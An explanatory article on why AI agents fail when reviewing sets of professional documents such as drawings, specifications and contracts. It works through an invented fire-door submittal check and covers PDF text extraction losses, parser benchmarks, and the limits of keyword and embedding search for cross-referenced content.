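# Reliability failures of AI agents in professional work across many documents

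## How does an AI agent work through a set of professional documents?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools over many steps. It opens a file, reads it and decides what to open next. Companies now give agents document work that people used to do, such as reading a contract together with its amendments, tracing a figure through a set of accounts, or comparing a builder's product with the drawings. A reliability failure in this work is a finished review with a wrong or missing finding. Agents often fail when the answer is spread over several documents, depends on the layout of a page, or takes many steps that depend on one another.

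### The fire door, an invented example

In this invented example, a contractor building a clinic wants to buy a fire door for opening 214, between a corridor and an escape stair. Before ordering, the contractor sends the architect a submittal, a package of product information for approval. It describes a steel door that resists fire for 60 minutes, closes itself and has smoke seals. The architect gives an agent the submittal and the project folder, and asks whether the door meets the project's requirements.

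The requirements lie in four places:

- Sheet A-601 carries the door schedule, a table with one row for each door. A sheet is one page of a set of drawings. The row for door 214 gives a size and a material, but the fire-rating column holds only the words "note 7, A-002". Next to the table is a drawing of the door with several callouts, short labels whose lines run to the parts they describe.
- Sheet A-002 lists the general notes. Under note 7, doors on escape stairs must have smoke seals and must comply with clause 2.4 of the specification section on steel doors.
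- The specification is the written volume that accompanies the drawings and sets out the required materials and workmanship, section by section. Under clause 2.4, the door must resist fire for 60 minutes and close itself.
- Amendment 3, which the architect issued two months later, is a two-page list of eleven changes. The sixth replaces "60" with "90" in clause 2.4. The words "fire door" and the number 214 appear nowhere in it.

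The right answer is no, because the door falls 30 minutes short. Anyone who reads no further than the specification will find every requirement met and approve it.

Together with the data sheet in the submittal, those four pages form the evidence set, the smallest set of pages needed to answer the question correctly. Cross-references, pointers in one place to content elsewhere, lead from the schedule to the note and from the note to the clause. No cross-reference leads from the clause to the amendment, although the amendment refers back to the clause. The old specification page is still in the folder and still looks valid.

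*AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on drawings, specifications and submittals from public-sector construction projects. It groups tasks by how much an agent has to look at: a single sheet, several sheets of one drawing set, or several documents, as in checking a submittal. The paper also traces many delays before construction to inconsistencies introduced while people write and revise the drawings, so a check that overlooks a revision can miss the inconsistencies it was meant to find.

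Lawyers meet the same structure when a liability cap in one clause is "subject to" another clause, depends on a term defined in a schedule, and was changed in a side letter the year after signing. An auditor follows a balance-sheet figure to a footnote and then to the next year's accounts, where the company has restated it. Sometimes no single document covers the period in question. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), a study of agents and people searching 800 PDF files, includes a question about surplus building-permit revenue in Minnesota from 2014 to 2019. One report covers 2014 to 2018, so the reader must also find the following year's report and add up the figures.

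EU law requires makers of construction products to issue a declaration of performance, which often states the product's fire protection class. For *AgenticIE*, Colakoglu, Solmaz and Fürst (2025) collected 80 of these declarations in German and English. The regulation specifies what a declaration must contain but not its data format, so manufacturers spread the values across running text and nested tables, some of which refer to other pages.

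### The agent and its harness

A language model cannot open a file on its own. The harness, which is the software around the model, opens files for it, gives it tools, runs its commands and manages the information it receives. A test of how good an agent is therefore measures the model and the harness working together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something, such as list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness carries out the request, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model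 again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message.

For the fire door, a sensible run might begin by listing the files in the project folder. The agent would then extract the text of sheet A-601, search it for "214", open sheet A-002 to read note 7, look up clause 2.4, check the folder for anything issued later, and only then write its finding. The full record of the steps and tool results is called the trajectory.

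The cycle ends when the model decides to write to the user, which can happen before the agent has opened the amendment. In some fields, a tester can check the agent's result against what actually happened. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that reports a flight as booked, where the real outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. The architect has no such database, so somebody has to repeat the check to learn whether door 214 complies.

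Each pass through the cycle also makes the prompt longer, and the prompt must fit within the context window, which is the largest number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that a model can use in one call. Instructions, tool results, page images and the model's own output all count toward this limit. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the context window to working memory. The company's current models have a limit of one million tokens.

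A million-token context window holds the text of only about 330 to 670 PDF pages, because each page's text typically uses 1,500 to 3,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's *PDF support*. Page images use additional tokens. The 800 files in *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* total 18,619 pages and 12.2 million tokens, enough to fill the window about twelve times. The longest file has 859 pages.

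Accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens in the window grows, an effect that Anthropic calls "context rot". When a conversation approaches the window's limit, harnesses usually compact it by replacing the history with a shorter version. Bolin notes that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and that Codex compacts automatically once the token count passes a threshold. An agent that read note 7 early in a long review may have only a one-line summary of it left by the time it needs the wording.

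So the agent has to choose what to read, and that choice depends on what form the pages take.

### How a page reaches the model

Most professional documents circulate as PDFs, a format designed to make a page look the same wherever someone prints it. Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues explain in *olmOCR* (2025) that a PDF stores single characters with their positions and fonts, and has no units such as headings or paragraphs. For example, the file stores the word "olmOCR" in the paper's title as six separate letters, each with its own coordinates. Software has to work out even the order in which to read the characters.

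Those stored characters form a text layer, which a program can copy or search. A scanned page is only an image of writing, so a search for "clause 2.4" will miss it until someone runs optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of letters into characters. The free program OCRmyPDF does this and adds the recognised text to the scan as a new layer. According to its documentation, it cannot recognise handwriting, so a search will still miss a correction written in pen on an old drawing. One folder can hold both kinds of file. Of the 80 declarations that Colakoglu and colleagues gathered, 65 had digital text and 15 were scans.

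An agent can read a page in several ways. Text extraction turns the page into a plain sequence of characters, usually without its layout. The common tool is pdftotext, which by default undoes columns and other physical layout to put the text in reading order, according to Oracle's *pdftotext* manual. This is convenient for prose but risky for a table such as a door schedule. Page rendering turns the page into an image for a model that can process images. Structured parsing converts the page into text that keeps its tables, regions, positions and references.

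The agent has two main ways to search for the right page. Keyword search looks for exact strings in files, such as "214" or "clause 2.4". Embedding search converts the query and each passage into lists of numbers and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's, so "door closer" can bring up "self-closing device". Either can miss a page like Amendment 3, which shares few words with the question and is not obviously about doors.

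Agents rely heavily on plain text. When Mankodiya and colleagues ran two coding agents, Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, on construction documents in early 2026, 77% of the runs used pdftotext. The agents differed more in how they handled images. Codex used the standard rendering tool in 96% of its runs and Claude Code in 32%. The researchers conclude that both agents applied their programming methods to the drawings, treating them as a folder of text to search. Newer models have since succeeded the ones they tested (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6).

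The agent does not always choose the form in which it receives a document. By default, Claude receives each PDF page as an image together with its extracted text. But according to Anthropic's documentation, one interface on Amazon's Bedrock service passes on only the text unless the developer turns on citations. A three-page file then takes about 1,000 tokens instead of 7,000, and the charts and drawings are missing. Because of this one setting, two firms could give the same model very different material from the same submittal.

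### Five stages at which the task can fail

The work between the folder and the finding falls into five stages. Each offers its own way to approve the wrong door.

| Stage | What has to happen | How the fire-door check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Convert | The PDF page becomes text or an image | The extracted text puts "note 7" in the row for door 215 |
| Locate | The agent finds the pages that hold the evidence | The agent never opens Amendment 3 |
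| Read | The agent takes the right fact from the page | The agent opens the amendment but takes the sixth change to concern clause 2.5 |
| Combine | The agent puts together facts from several pages | The agent has both figures, 60 and 90, and lets the older one stand |
| Report | The agent writes up what it found | The agent's notes have the door 30 minutes short, but its summary lists the door as compliant |

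In every row, the architect could receive the same sentence, "Door 214 complies", and could not tell from it which of the five cases had occurred. *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) addresses this problem. Different faults can produce the same wrong answer, and a total score does not show which fault occurred. The study sorts failures into representation, selection and reasoning. Representation corresponds to conversion here, selection to location, and reasoning to reading, combining and reporting. Separating these last three steps is useful for professional work because a better page image may fix a misread digit but will not help an agent that does not know an amendment overrides a specification.

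Other researchers divide the work differently. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* separates location errors into opening the wrong document and opening the right document at the wrong page. *DocScope* (2026) examined nearly 200 wrong answers about long documents and found that the main source of error changes along the way, from finding the evidence, to perceiving it correctly, to understanding the question and reasoning about it. *Fine-MFA* (2026), a scheme for tracing the errors of agents that work with both images and text, includes keeping information intact between steps as one of its six stages. Under the five-stage account, if an agent reads a fact correctly but loses it when the harness compacts its history, that counts as a failure to combine.

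The stages describe kinds of work more than a fixed order, because an agent returns to earlier stages as it learns more. For example, it reads note 7, learns of clause 2.4 and goes back to searching. In the experiments in *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems*, by contrast, the pipeline ran each stage once, in order.

An early error can affect later steps in the same way. Suppose the extracted text has moved "note 7" down a row. Door 214 now seems to have no fire rating, so the agent searches the specification and finds a clause on ordinary corridor doors, which must resist fire for only 30 minutes. The contractor's door resists fire for 60 minutes, so the agent approves it. Each step after the first is reasonable given the one before. No tool reports an error and the write-up looks complete, so this is a silent error, a mistake in delivered work that neither the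 tools nor the agent's own report reveals.

In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) study this process in agents that answer questions through a chain of searches. They plant a known fault at one step, such as an irrelevant document or a single altered fact, and let the agent continue. Irrelevant evidence from the first search can distort the wording of the second, and the error may become visible only in the final answer. A later search can also correct it. If the clinic's agent lists the files in the folder again before writing up and opens Amendment 3, it will find clause 2.4 and may go back to check which doors that clause covers.

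## What is lost when a page is turned into text?

An agent can only search, read and combine what the conversion to text preserves. A PDF positions each character individually, so text extraction has to rebuild every word, column and table cell from the characters' coordinates.

### From coordinates to lines of text

An extractor usually starts by joining characters that sit close together on one baseline into words, treating wider gaps as spaces. It joins words at the same height into lines. Then it looks for tall strips of white space that might separate columns, to decide whether to read down the first column or straight across the page. All of these steps depend on distances, so a narrow gap between two columns can cause errors. The extractor drops anything that is not a character, including ruled lines, boxes, shading and arrows.

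Tables lose the most, because in many PDFs a table is only text lined up on the page. Suppose the data sheet in the fire-door submittal contains this invented table of fire resistance in minutes. "Steel frame" and "Timber frame" are merged headers, each centred over two columns. The manufacturer has never tested a glazed version of model D2, so two cells are blank.

| Model | Steel frame | | Timber frame | |
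|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Solid | Glazed | Solid | Glazed |
| D1 | 90 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| D2 | 90 | | 60 | |

A plain extractor could turn it into this:

```
Model Steel frame Timber frame
Solid Glazed Solid Glazed
D1 90 60 60 30
D2 90 60
```

A blank cell contains no characters, so the extractor writes nothing for it and the values after it shift left. The 60 in the last row now comes second, which puts it under "Glazed" and "Steel frame". If the architect asks whether a glazed D2 in a steel frame resists fire for 60 minutes, the agent will find the 60 and answer yes, although on the page it belongs to a solid door in a timber frame. Because some headers are merged, the first line also has only three entries for five columns, and the agent has to work out which columns each heading covers.

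pdftotext has an optional setting that pads lines with spaces to imitate the page's layout. This would leave a visible gap in D2's row, but the agent would still have to count spaces to tell which column each number is in.

A structured parser typically divides the page into regions such as paragraphs, tables and pictures, recognises the text in each, and works out the rows and columns of any table. It can then write the table in HTML, which lets a heading span two columns and keeps empty cells in place. Some parsers also return the coordinates of each region, so a person can trace a number back to the page. A vision-language model, a language model that accepts images, can attempt all of this in one pass.

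### What goes missing

A parser can reproduce a table's figures correctly but put the wrong headings on its columns. *ParseBench* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an income statement in which the headings for 2003 and 2004 are swapped, so that every figure in those columns is assigned to the wrong year. Subscription revenue of $270,410, for instance, moves from 2003 to 2004. Two standard measures of table similarity still score this version at 0.998 and 0.999 out of 1, because only two cells differ.

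Parsing can also scramble the reading order. On a three-column page of the US Federal Register, the commercial parser Extend read straight across the columns. It joined "DEPARTMENT OF ENERGY" at the top of the first column with "to receive specific instructions" from the second, and then with a description of an energy company from the third.

Formatting can reverse the meaning of words. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) explain in *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* that a strikethrough in a PDF is a thin line drawn across the letters, and a highlight is a coloured rectangle behind them. Plain extraction keeps the letters and drops the line. A price list that strikes out $49.99 and prints $39.99 beside it becomes "$49.99 $39.99", and both prices look equally valid. Likewise, a struck-out contract clause appears to be still in force.

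Superscripts become ordinary text. "See note¹" becomes "See note1", which breaks the link to the footnote, and 10⁹ becomes 109. In *ParseBench-2*, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) class a lost exponent and a lost strikethrough as critical errors, meaning ones that can mislead a reader.

Converters also lose formatting from Word files, even though these files store it explicitly. When someone edits with tracked changes, Word wraps deleted text in one kind of element and inserted text in another. A simple converter reads only the text directly inside each paragraph and skips both elements, so it can miss inserted text that is now in force. Zhao and colleagues checked 28 recorded revisions and found that plain-text conversion lost the value entirely in 16 and returned only the superseded value in three.

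Page headers, footers, footnotes and comments are stored in separate parts of a Word file, which the same simple converter does not read. A page header often carries the version number and effective date, which an agent needs to tell an old specification from a current one. Zhao and colleagues tested four existing conversion methods on eight footnote questions from Microsoft's own benchmark, and all four scored zero. Their own parser had also missed headers and footers until Microsoft's questions exposed the gap.

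Text extraction also loses what the labels in a drawing point to. The file stores a callout's line as a separate stroke, so the words "smoke seal" remain but nothing connects them to the edge of the door. Agents that rely on pdftotext for drawings, as coding agents often do, don't get that connection.

### Why the text still looks complete

These losses are hard to notice because the words are still there, the sentences are mostly grammatical and the extractor reports success. In a test on PDF pages, Zhao and colleagues looked for 126 passages with formatting such as bold, highlighting or strikethrough. Plain extraction returned the text of 107 of them but none of the formatting. A check for missing files, empty fields or unusually short output would have found nothing wrong.

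Three researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business sells a document parser called Textract, call this silent cue loss. Their study, published in October 2026, measures its effects in Word documents. They scanned 6,462 policy documents and found that 32.8% contained red text or a visible highlight. In 10.3%, the colour or highlight fell on a sentence that states an obligation, where losing it could change what a reader thinks they must do.

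The main experiment used 84 documents in which the author had marked some requirements and left others plain, with 332 marked and 4,192 unmarked. Each model had to list every requirement that the author had singled out for special attention. The answer key came from the formatting stored in the files, and a program, not a model, checked the answers by matching each requirement's opening words. Only 76 to 79 of the documents counted in any one run.

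The score is F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Precision is the share of the model's listed requirements that the author had marked, and recall is the share of marked requirements that the model listed. Each model received the same documents through different converters. The researchers' own parser and the existing tool docx2python both keep the formatting, but the researchers' parser also adds labels, such as "critical warning" for red text.

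| Model | Formatting kept and labelled | docx2python | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.687 | 0.586 | 0.075 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.629 | 0.499 | 0.048 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.615 | 0.544 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0.534 | 0.510 | 0.045 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.358 | 0.263 | 0.068 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.164 | 0.180 | 0.018 |

Plain text ruined the result for all six models. A stronger model does not help, because the formatting is lost before the model receives the text. The good score for docx2python undercuts the paper's statement that every mainstream converter discards this formatting. Even with the formatting intact, Claude Sonnet 5 listed only about 9% of the marked requirements, though almost everything it listed was correct.

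The researchers argue that an agent without the cue guesses, which is more dangerous than leaving things out. That holds for docling, an open-source converter. With docling, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.150 and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the unmarked requirements, against about 1% with the researchers' parser. But with plain text, the model mostly left things out and wrongly flagged only 0.5%, fewer than with the formatting intact.

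Much of the drop also comes from the choice of question, which nobody could answer well from the wording alone. When the researchers trained a classifier on only the text, it separated marked from unmarked requirements with a score of 0.664, where 0.5 is chance. So the experiment shows that conversion destroys the cue, but not how often a missing cue spoils an ordinary review. Results on Microsoft's benchmark also depended on the question. Plain text scored 0.977 on 59 questions about a document's text and 0.916 on 143 about tables, but 0.083 on 24 about fonts.

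When the researchers removed one kind of formatting at a time, highlighting and colour accounted for nearly the whole effect, and strikethrough for none of it. This is weak evidence that losing strikethrough is harmless, because the answer key consisted only of red and highlighted requirements, so the score could hardly have changed.

### How well do current parsers do?

ParseBench, released in April 2026, is a test of document parsers. LlamaIndex, which sells a parser called LlamaParse, built the test. It contains 2,078 pages from about 1,180 documents, mostly from insurance, finance and government. Zhang and colleagues score each parser separately on five dimensions and average the scores.

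To score a parser's table, the program treats each row as a record in which every value belongs to a heading. It pairs the table's rows with those of the correct table. For each pair, it divides the number of cells that agree by the number of headings that appear in either row. It then adds up these fractions and divides the total by the number of rows in the larger table.

If a parser rebuilt the fire-door table by filling each row from the left, D1 would be correct in all five cells and score 1. D2 would be correct in three (the model name, the 90 and the last blank) and score 0.6. The table would score 0.8, even though it would wrongly show an untested door as certified. The published table score is the average of this record-based score and an older measure that compares the two grids cell by cell. On the income statement with the swapped years, the record-based measure gives 0.480.

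In November 2026 LlamaIndex released a successor, ParseBench-2, which has 4,317 pages and adds a sixth dimension for forms. The last column below shows the best result among the ten highest-ranked systems on ParseBench-2.

| Dimension | What counts as correct | Best score, April 2026 | Best score, ParseBench-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | Values stand under the right headings | 90.7 (LlamaParse Agentic) | 94.6 (LlamaParse Agentic Plus) |
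| Charts | Data points have the right value and labels | 78.1 (LlamaParse Agentic) | 92.6 (LlamaParse Agentic Plus) |
| Text | Nothing is missing, invented or out of order | 90.0 (Dots OCR 1.5) | 92.7 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Formatting | Strikethrough, superscripts, bold and headings survive | 85.2 (LlamaParse Agentic) | 93.6 (LlamaParse Agentic Plus) |
| Visual grounding | Each block has the right place, type and content | 80.6 (LlamaParse Agentic) | 88.6 (LlamaParse Cost Effective) |

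LlamaParse Agentic led the first version with 84.9 overall, and LlamaParse Agentic Plus leads the second with 90.1, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 85.7. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable because both the pages and the scoring changed. Among the weakest results in April, the parsers from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Extend each scored below 2% on charts, and Textract and docling scored below 4% on formatting.

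Doulcet and colleagues changed the scoring because a serious mistake on a long page can have little or no effect on the score. In one case, the parser Mistral OCR invented a table of percentages. The first version's text measure gave that output 98.6, the same score as an output without the table. ParseBench-2 scores how much content the parser recovered and caps that score at a ceiling that falls with each serious error. The output with the invented table now gets 58.7, and the one without it gets 100.

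Small leads on such rankings mean little. Reducto, which sells a competing parser, ran eight products on 12 public benchmarks, then repeated the runs with every page tilted by two to four degrees, as in a careless scan. According to Reducto's *Introducing BenchBench*, first place changed on six of the 12. Reducto also found that ParseBench-2 had given a score of zero to a table in which a parser had kept every number but put two related figures in one cell instead of on separate rows. Reducto prefers to have a language model judge the outputs using a method Reducto wrote, and its own parser wins most of those comparisons. LlamaIndex also comes first on the benchmarks it built. A firm choosing between them would learn more by testing both on a sample of its own documents.

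Neither version of ParseBench gives credit for font colour, one of the two cues that mattered most in the Amazon study. A visual grounding score covers whole blocks, such as paragraphs and pictures, so it does not test whether a parser can follow a line from a label to part of a drawing.

### Why page images do not remove the problem

Rendering the page as an image keeps strikethroughs, colours and blank cells, but the model then has to read the characters itself and can misread them. A text layer that a program created contains the exact characters, even if extraction puts them in the wrong order. Working from an image of the Federal Register page, Claude Haiku 4.5 mixed up entries from the second and third columns, changed a telephone number from 502-6522 to 502-6532, and turned the company name "EDF Renewables" into "EDF25 Borrowing". A reader could catch the company name because it looks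 odd, but would have no reason to suspect the telephone number.

Image resolution also limits what an agent can read. If a harness renders every page with 2,000 pixels along its longer edge, a character 2.5 millimetres tall is about 17 pixels high on an A4 page. On an A1 drawing sheet, which is nearly three times as long, the same character is about six pixels high, and a 6 may look just like an 8. The agent can enlarge part of the sheet, but only if it knows which part to enlarge. Zhang and colleagues say they have yet to add very high-resolution pages and dense technical documents to their benchmark, so good scores on it are weak evidence that an agent can read large drawings.

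A model can also read the words on a page correctly but fail to locate them. Visual grounding means linking a statement to the exact mark or region it describes. In April, GPT-5 Mini scored 82.3 for text and 6.2 for visual grounding, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 78.7 and 6.7. Both are small models, run with little or no extra reasoning to keep costs down. On ParseBench-2, Claude Opus 5.5 reaches 86.2 for visual grounding and a version of Gemini 4 reaches 88.1, so this weakness is now much smaller in the best models. Some new products still lack visual grounding. According to the *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), OCRia-1, which converts page images, does not output the position of anything it reads, so a reviewer who doubts one of its figures has to find it on the page by eye.

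Images also cost more. In ParseBench-2, Claude Opus 5.5 cost 6.5 cents a page. At that rate, one pass through the 18,619-page archive described earlier would cost about $1,200. The cheapest LlamaParse setting, which scored about one point lower overall, would cost about $74. Cohere's Parse 5, a small model that reads page images, would cost about $28 at the price Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere Parse 5 loses the benchmark on points*. Parse 5 scores lower than the larger general-purpose models on the three ParseBench dimensions that Cohere published.

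Because of this overhead, an agent with a large archive has good reason to search the extracted text and render only the pages that match. But the search may miss a page whose text was scrambled in extraction, and the agent then won't know to look at the image, which would have shown the correct text.

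## Why does search miss cross-referenced content?

Search can miss the right page even when the extracted text is perfect. A cross-reference such as "see note 7" or "subject to clause 12" often gives little more than a location, and the page at that location may share no distinctive words with the question. A person can turn straight to the numbered note or clause, but an agent often has to find it with a search tool. Keyword search and embedding search fail at this in different ways.

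### Keyword search needs the right string

Many keyword-search tools rank matching pages with BM25, a formula that scores pages higher when the query's words occur often, gives rare words more weight than common ones, and corrects for page length.

A reference on a drawing may read only "4/A5.1", meaning detail 4 on sheet A5.1. Searching for that string finds the places that refer to the detail, but usually not the detail itself, which has a "4" beneath it and "A5.1" in the corner of the sheet. Contracts have the same problem. A search for "clause 12" finds every provision that is "subject to clause 12", but may miss clause 12 itself because it begins "12. Limitation of liability". Searching for "12" alone also brings up dates, prices and page numbers.

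Writers also refer to the same place in many ways. *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) tested a program that extracts cross-references from two EU laws. The program found 196 of the 232 references in the General Data Protection Regulation (84%) and 306 of the 350 in the AI Act (87%), with only one false extraction. It missed, for example, "paragraphs 1 and 2" in Article 14(3) of the data protection law. The phrase doesn't name an article, so readers must know which article it appears in to understand it.

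Keyword search also fails when the query and the document use different words. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, using short invented profiles of people and the things they like. The keyword search method BM25 did very well when the question and the profile used the same word. When the researchers replaced words in the profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", its score fell by more than 89%, while the score of one embedding model, Qwen3 Embedding, fell by 39%.

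### Embedding search ranks by likeness

Embedding search handles synonyms better because it compares meanings. It computes each passage's vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, before anyone asks a question.

Search that ranks passages by similarity in meaning is poor at finding exceptions, definitions and amendments. A question about a door's fire resistance resembles the clause on fire resistance, but it hardly resembles an amendment that reads "for 60 read 90". Search can also return the wrong passage because legal documents reuse the same wording, so many wrong passages resemble the question as closely as the right one does. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) warns that an answer loses its legal validity if the search takes a clause from a similar but different contract.

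Most systems also split documents into chunks of about a paragraph and compute a separate vector for each. This can separate a reference from the text it refers to. For example, one chunk of a Polish law gives the payment dates for "the specific purpose grant referred to in paragraph 1". The grant pays for textbooks at art schools, but this information appears only in the chunk with paragraph 1. A search for "textbook subsidy payment date" therefore matches the chunk with paragraph 1 better than the chunk with the payment dates.

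*CRAwLeR* (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026), a student thesis at the IT University of Copenhagen, tested search on passages of Danish and Polish law whose relevance becomes clear only through a cross-reference. One Danish question asks whether the state pays for free counselling for children with disabilities and their families. The answer is in section 201, under which the state pays for the consulting function "according to section 163". Only section 163 mentions the children, the families and the free advice.

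A language model wrote the questions, and the researchers discarded every one for which ordinary keyword or embedding search put the right passage in the top ten. This left 158 Danish and 300 Polish questions. Ordinary search therefore scores zero on this test by design, and that score doesn't measure how often it fails on legal questions in general. The researchers checked 28 questions in each language by hand and found 24 of the Danish and 22 of the Polish ones sound.

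To improve search, the researchers had another language model read each whole document and write a short description of every chunk, which they placed before the chunk's text. The best search then ranked the right passage in the top ten for 55% of the Danish questions and 59% of the Polish ones, but ranked it first for only 17% and 19%.

Many failures came from descriptions that left out what the reference meant. Under one Danish provision, the municipality allocates vacant homes for the elderly "except per § 55". The description covered waiting lists and the order of allocation but not the exception, which was the subject of the question. When a smaller model wrote the descriptions, the Polish score fell from 59% to 42%. Switching to a weaker embedding model made almost no difference.

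Even with the descriptions, embedding search ranked at least one referenced passage above the passage with the answer for 16 of the 24 sound Danish questions and 17 of the 22 Polish ones. An agent that finds section 163 this way has half of the evidence, but nothing in that section would lead it to the answer in section 201, because the reference only runs from section 201 to section 163.

### One missed link in the fire-door check

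Amendment 3 also refers to clause 2.4 without the clause referring back to it. Suppose the agent follows the references from the door schedule to note 7 and then to clause 2.4, which requires the door to resist fire for 60 minutes. The sixth change in the amendment raises this to 90 minutes, but its text is only "2.4: for 60 read 90", and the specification section is named in a heading at the top of the page.

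A keyword search for "clause 2.4" finds note 7, which contains those words, but misses the amendment, which contains only "2.4". A search for "2.4" finds the amendment, along with every dimension of 2.4 metres and clause 2.4 of every other section.

An embedding search for "fire resistance required for steel doors" ranks the old clause first because the clause covers that subject. The amendment is harder to find. If the software splits it into its eleven changes, the relevant one, the sixth, is a chunk with two figures and a clause number, and its heading is in another chunk. If the amendment is one chunk, its vector mostly reflects the ten other changes, which might concern paint and ceiling tiles.

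The agent has no obvious reason to run any of these searches. It already has a 60-minute fire-resistance requirement and a door that meets it, so it approves the door.

### The chance of finding everything

A search tool that usually finds any given page can still fail on most questions that need several pages. If an agent finds each page with probability r, independently of the others, it finds all k pages with probability r^k. The evidence set for door 214 has five pages, so if r is 0.9, the chance of finding all five is 0.9^5, or about 0.59.

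| Chance of finding each page | All of 2 pages | All of 5 pages | All of 10 pages | All of 20 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

In real searches, whether the agent finds one page can depend on whether it finds another. If several of the pages are in one scanned file without a text layer, the agent will tend to miss them together, which makes the chance of finding everything higher than the table gives. For five pages at 90% each, that chance could be anywhere from 50%, if the agent never misses two pages at once, to 90%, if it always finds or misses all five.

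In a chain of references, missing one page also hides the pages after it. If only note 7 mentions clause 2.4, an agent that never opens the note does not learn that the clause exists. Suppose an agent has to find five pages and has a 0.9 probability of finding each one it looks for. It finds all five 59% of the time, whether it searches for each separately or has to follow links from one page to the next. But it finds only 3.7 pages on average when following links, compared with 4.5 when searching separately.

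Average recall can make a system look much safer than it is. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026) describes a program that extracts the tax-law articles cited in French court decisions. It finds at least one article in nearly every decision but only about half of all cited articles. If a decision cites four articles and a program has an independent 50% chance of finding each, it will find at least one 94% of the time but all four only 6% of the time. Many of the missed citations were late in long decisions, beyond the text the program processed.

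### Can one query bring up the whole evidence set?

The pages of an evidence set may have nothing in common except the references between them. To return all five pages for door 214, a single embedding query would have to be closer to each of them (a table, a general note, a specification clause, a list of corrections and a manufacturer's data sheet) than to anything else in the folder.

Weller and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Johns Hopkins University, proved a limit on this. Take n documents and suppose that, for every possible set of k documents, some query returns exactly that set. Suppose also that every document in the set outscores every other document by at least 2γ, a safety gap that protects the ranking from small errors. If C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents, the number of dimensions d (the length of each vector) must satisfy:

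d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

The proof bounds how many queries can each return a different set of documents. All vectors have length 1. Two queries that return different sets must be at least 2γ apart, because otherwise their document scores would be too similar. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore do not overlap, and all of them fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing the volumes shows that there can be at most (1 + 1/γ)^d such queries.

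With γ at 0.1, which the researchers consider roughly standard, a search system needs embeddings with at least 33 dimensions to return any set of 10 documents from 10,000. To return any set of 1,000 from a million, it needs at least 3,296. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, and most web search systems use fewer than 1,000. The limit could matter for a web search engine, but the minimum number of dimensions for one building's project folder is far too low to explain a search failure there.

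Real embedding models fail well before they reach the limit set by their number of dimensions. Weller and colleagues built a test of 50,000 invented profiles and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?", each with two correct answers. The leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct profiles into their top 100 results. With only 46 profiles, they could not get all the correct ones into the top 20. Yet when the researchers adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers, 12 dimensions were enough for those 46 profiles. The models had up to 4,096, so a shortage of dimensions cannot explain the failure.

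By contrast, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that the number of dimensions needed for a nearly optimal safety gap grows only with the logarithm of the number of documents. For sets of k documents out of n, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient. In their experiments, one standard training objective succeeded in far fewer dimensions than another.

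Their proof shows that good vectors exist, but it doesn't show that a model can compute them from the text. The software computes the vector for Amendment 3 from the amendment's own words, before anyone asks about door 214. The best possible safety gap also shrinks as the set grows. In the setting that Bangachev and colleagues study, the gap is at most about 1/√k for a set of k documents, or 0.45 for five documents and 0.1 for 100. A query that has to return many unrelated pages therefore leaves little room for error, however long the vectors are.

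### Finding every place that refers to something

Some professional questions have no fixed number of answers. Suppose the architect wants to withdraw note 7 and asks the agent for every place in the project that relies on it. A search for "note 7" finds the door schedule, but also note 7 on all the other sheets. It misses "notes 5 to 9", "the notes on A-002" and a sentence in the specification about "the general requirements for stair doors". To find all of these by searching, the agent would need to know every phrase the writers used, which it can learn only by reading the pages.

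An agent also cannot tell from a ranked list that nothing is missing. If 30 pages refer to the note and the tool returns five pages per query, each list will omit at least 25 of them. When a later search returns nothing new, either the agent has found everything or its queries all miss the same pages. The only sure method is to check every page, including those no search returned.

Reading every document works when the collection is small. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions in a single prompt, and it answered every question correctly. The best embedding model ranked fewer than 60% of the correct profiles in its top two. A project folder with thousands of pages does not fit in one prompt, so the agent has to read it in parts and record which pages it has checked.

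### MADQA: searching 800 PDFs

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* reports the largest direct comparison of agents and people at this kind of search, using a test called MADQA. People wrote its 2,250 questions and marked the evidence for each one. About 8% of the questions need several pages of one document and 9% need several documents. The rest need only one page, so MADQA is easier in this respect than the fire-door check.

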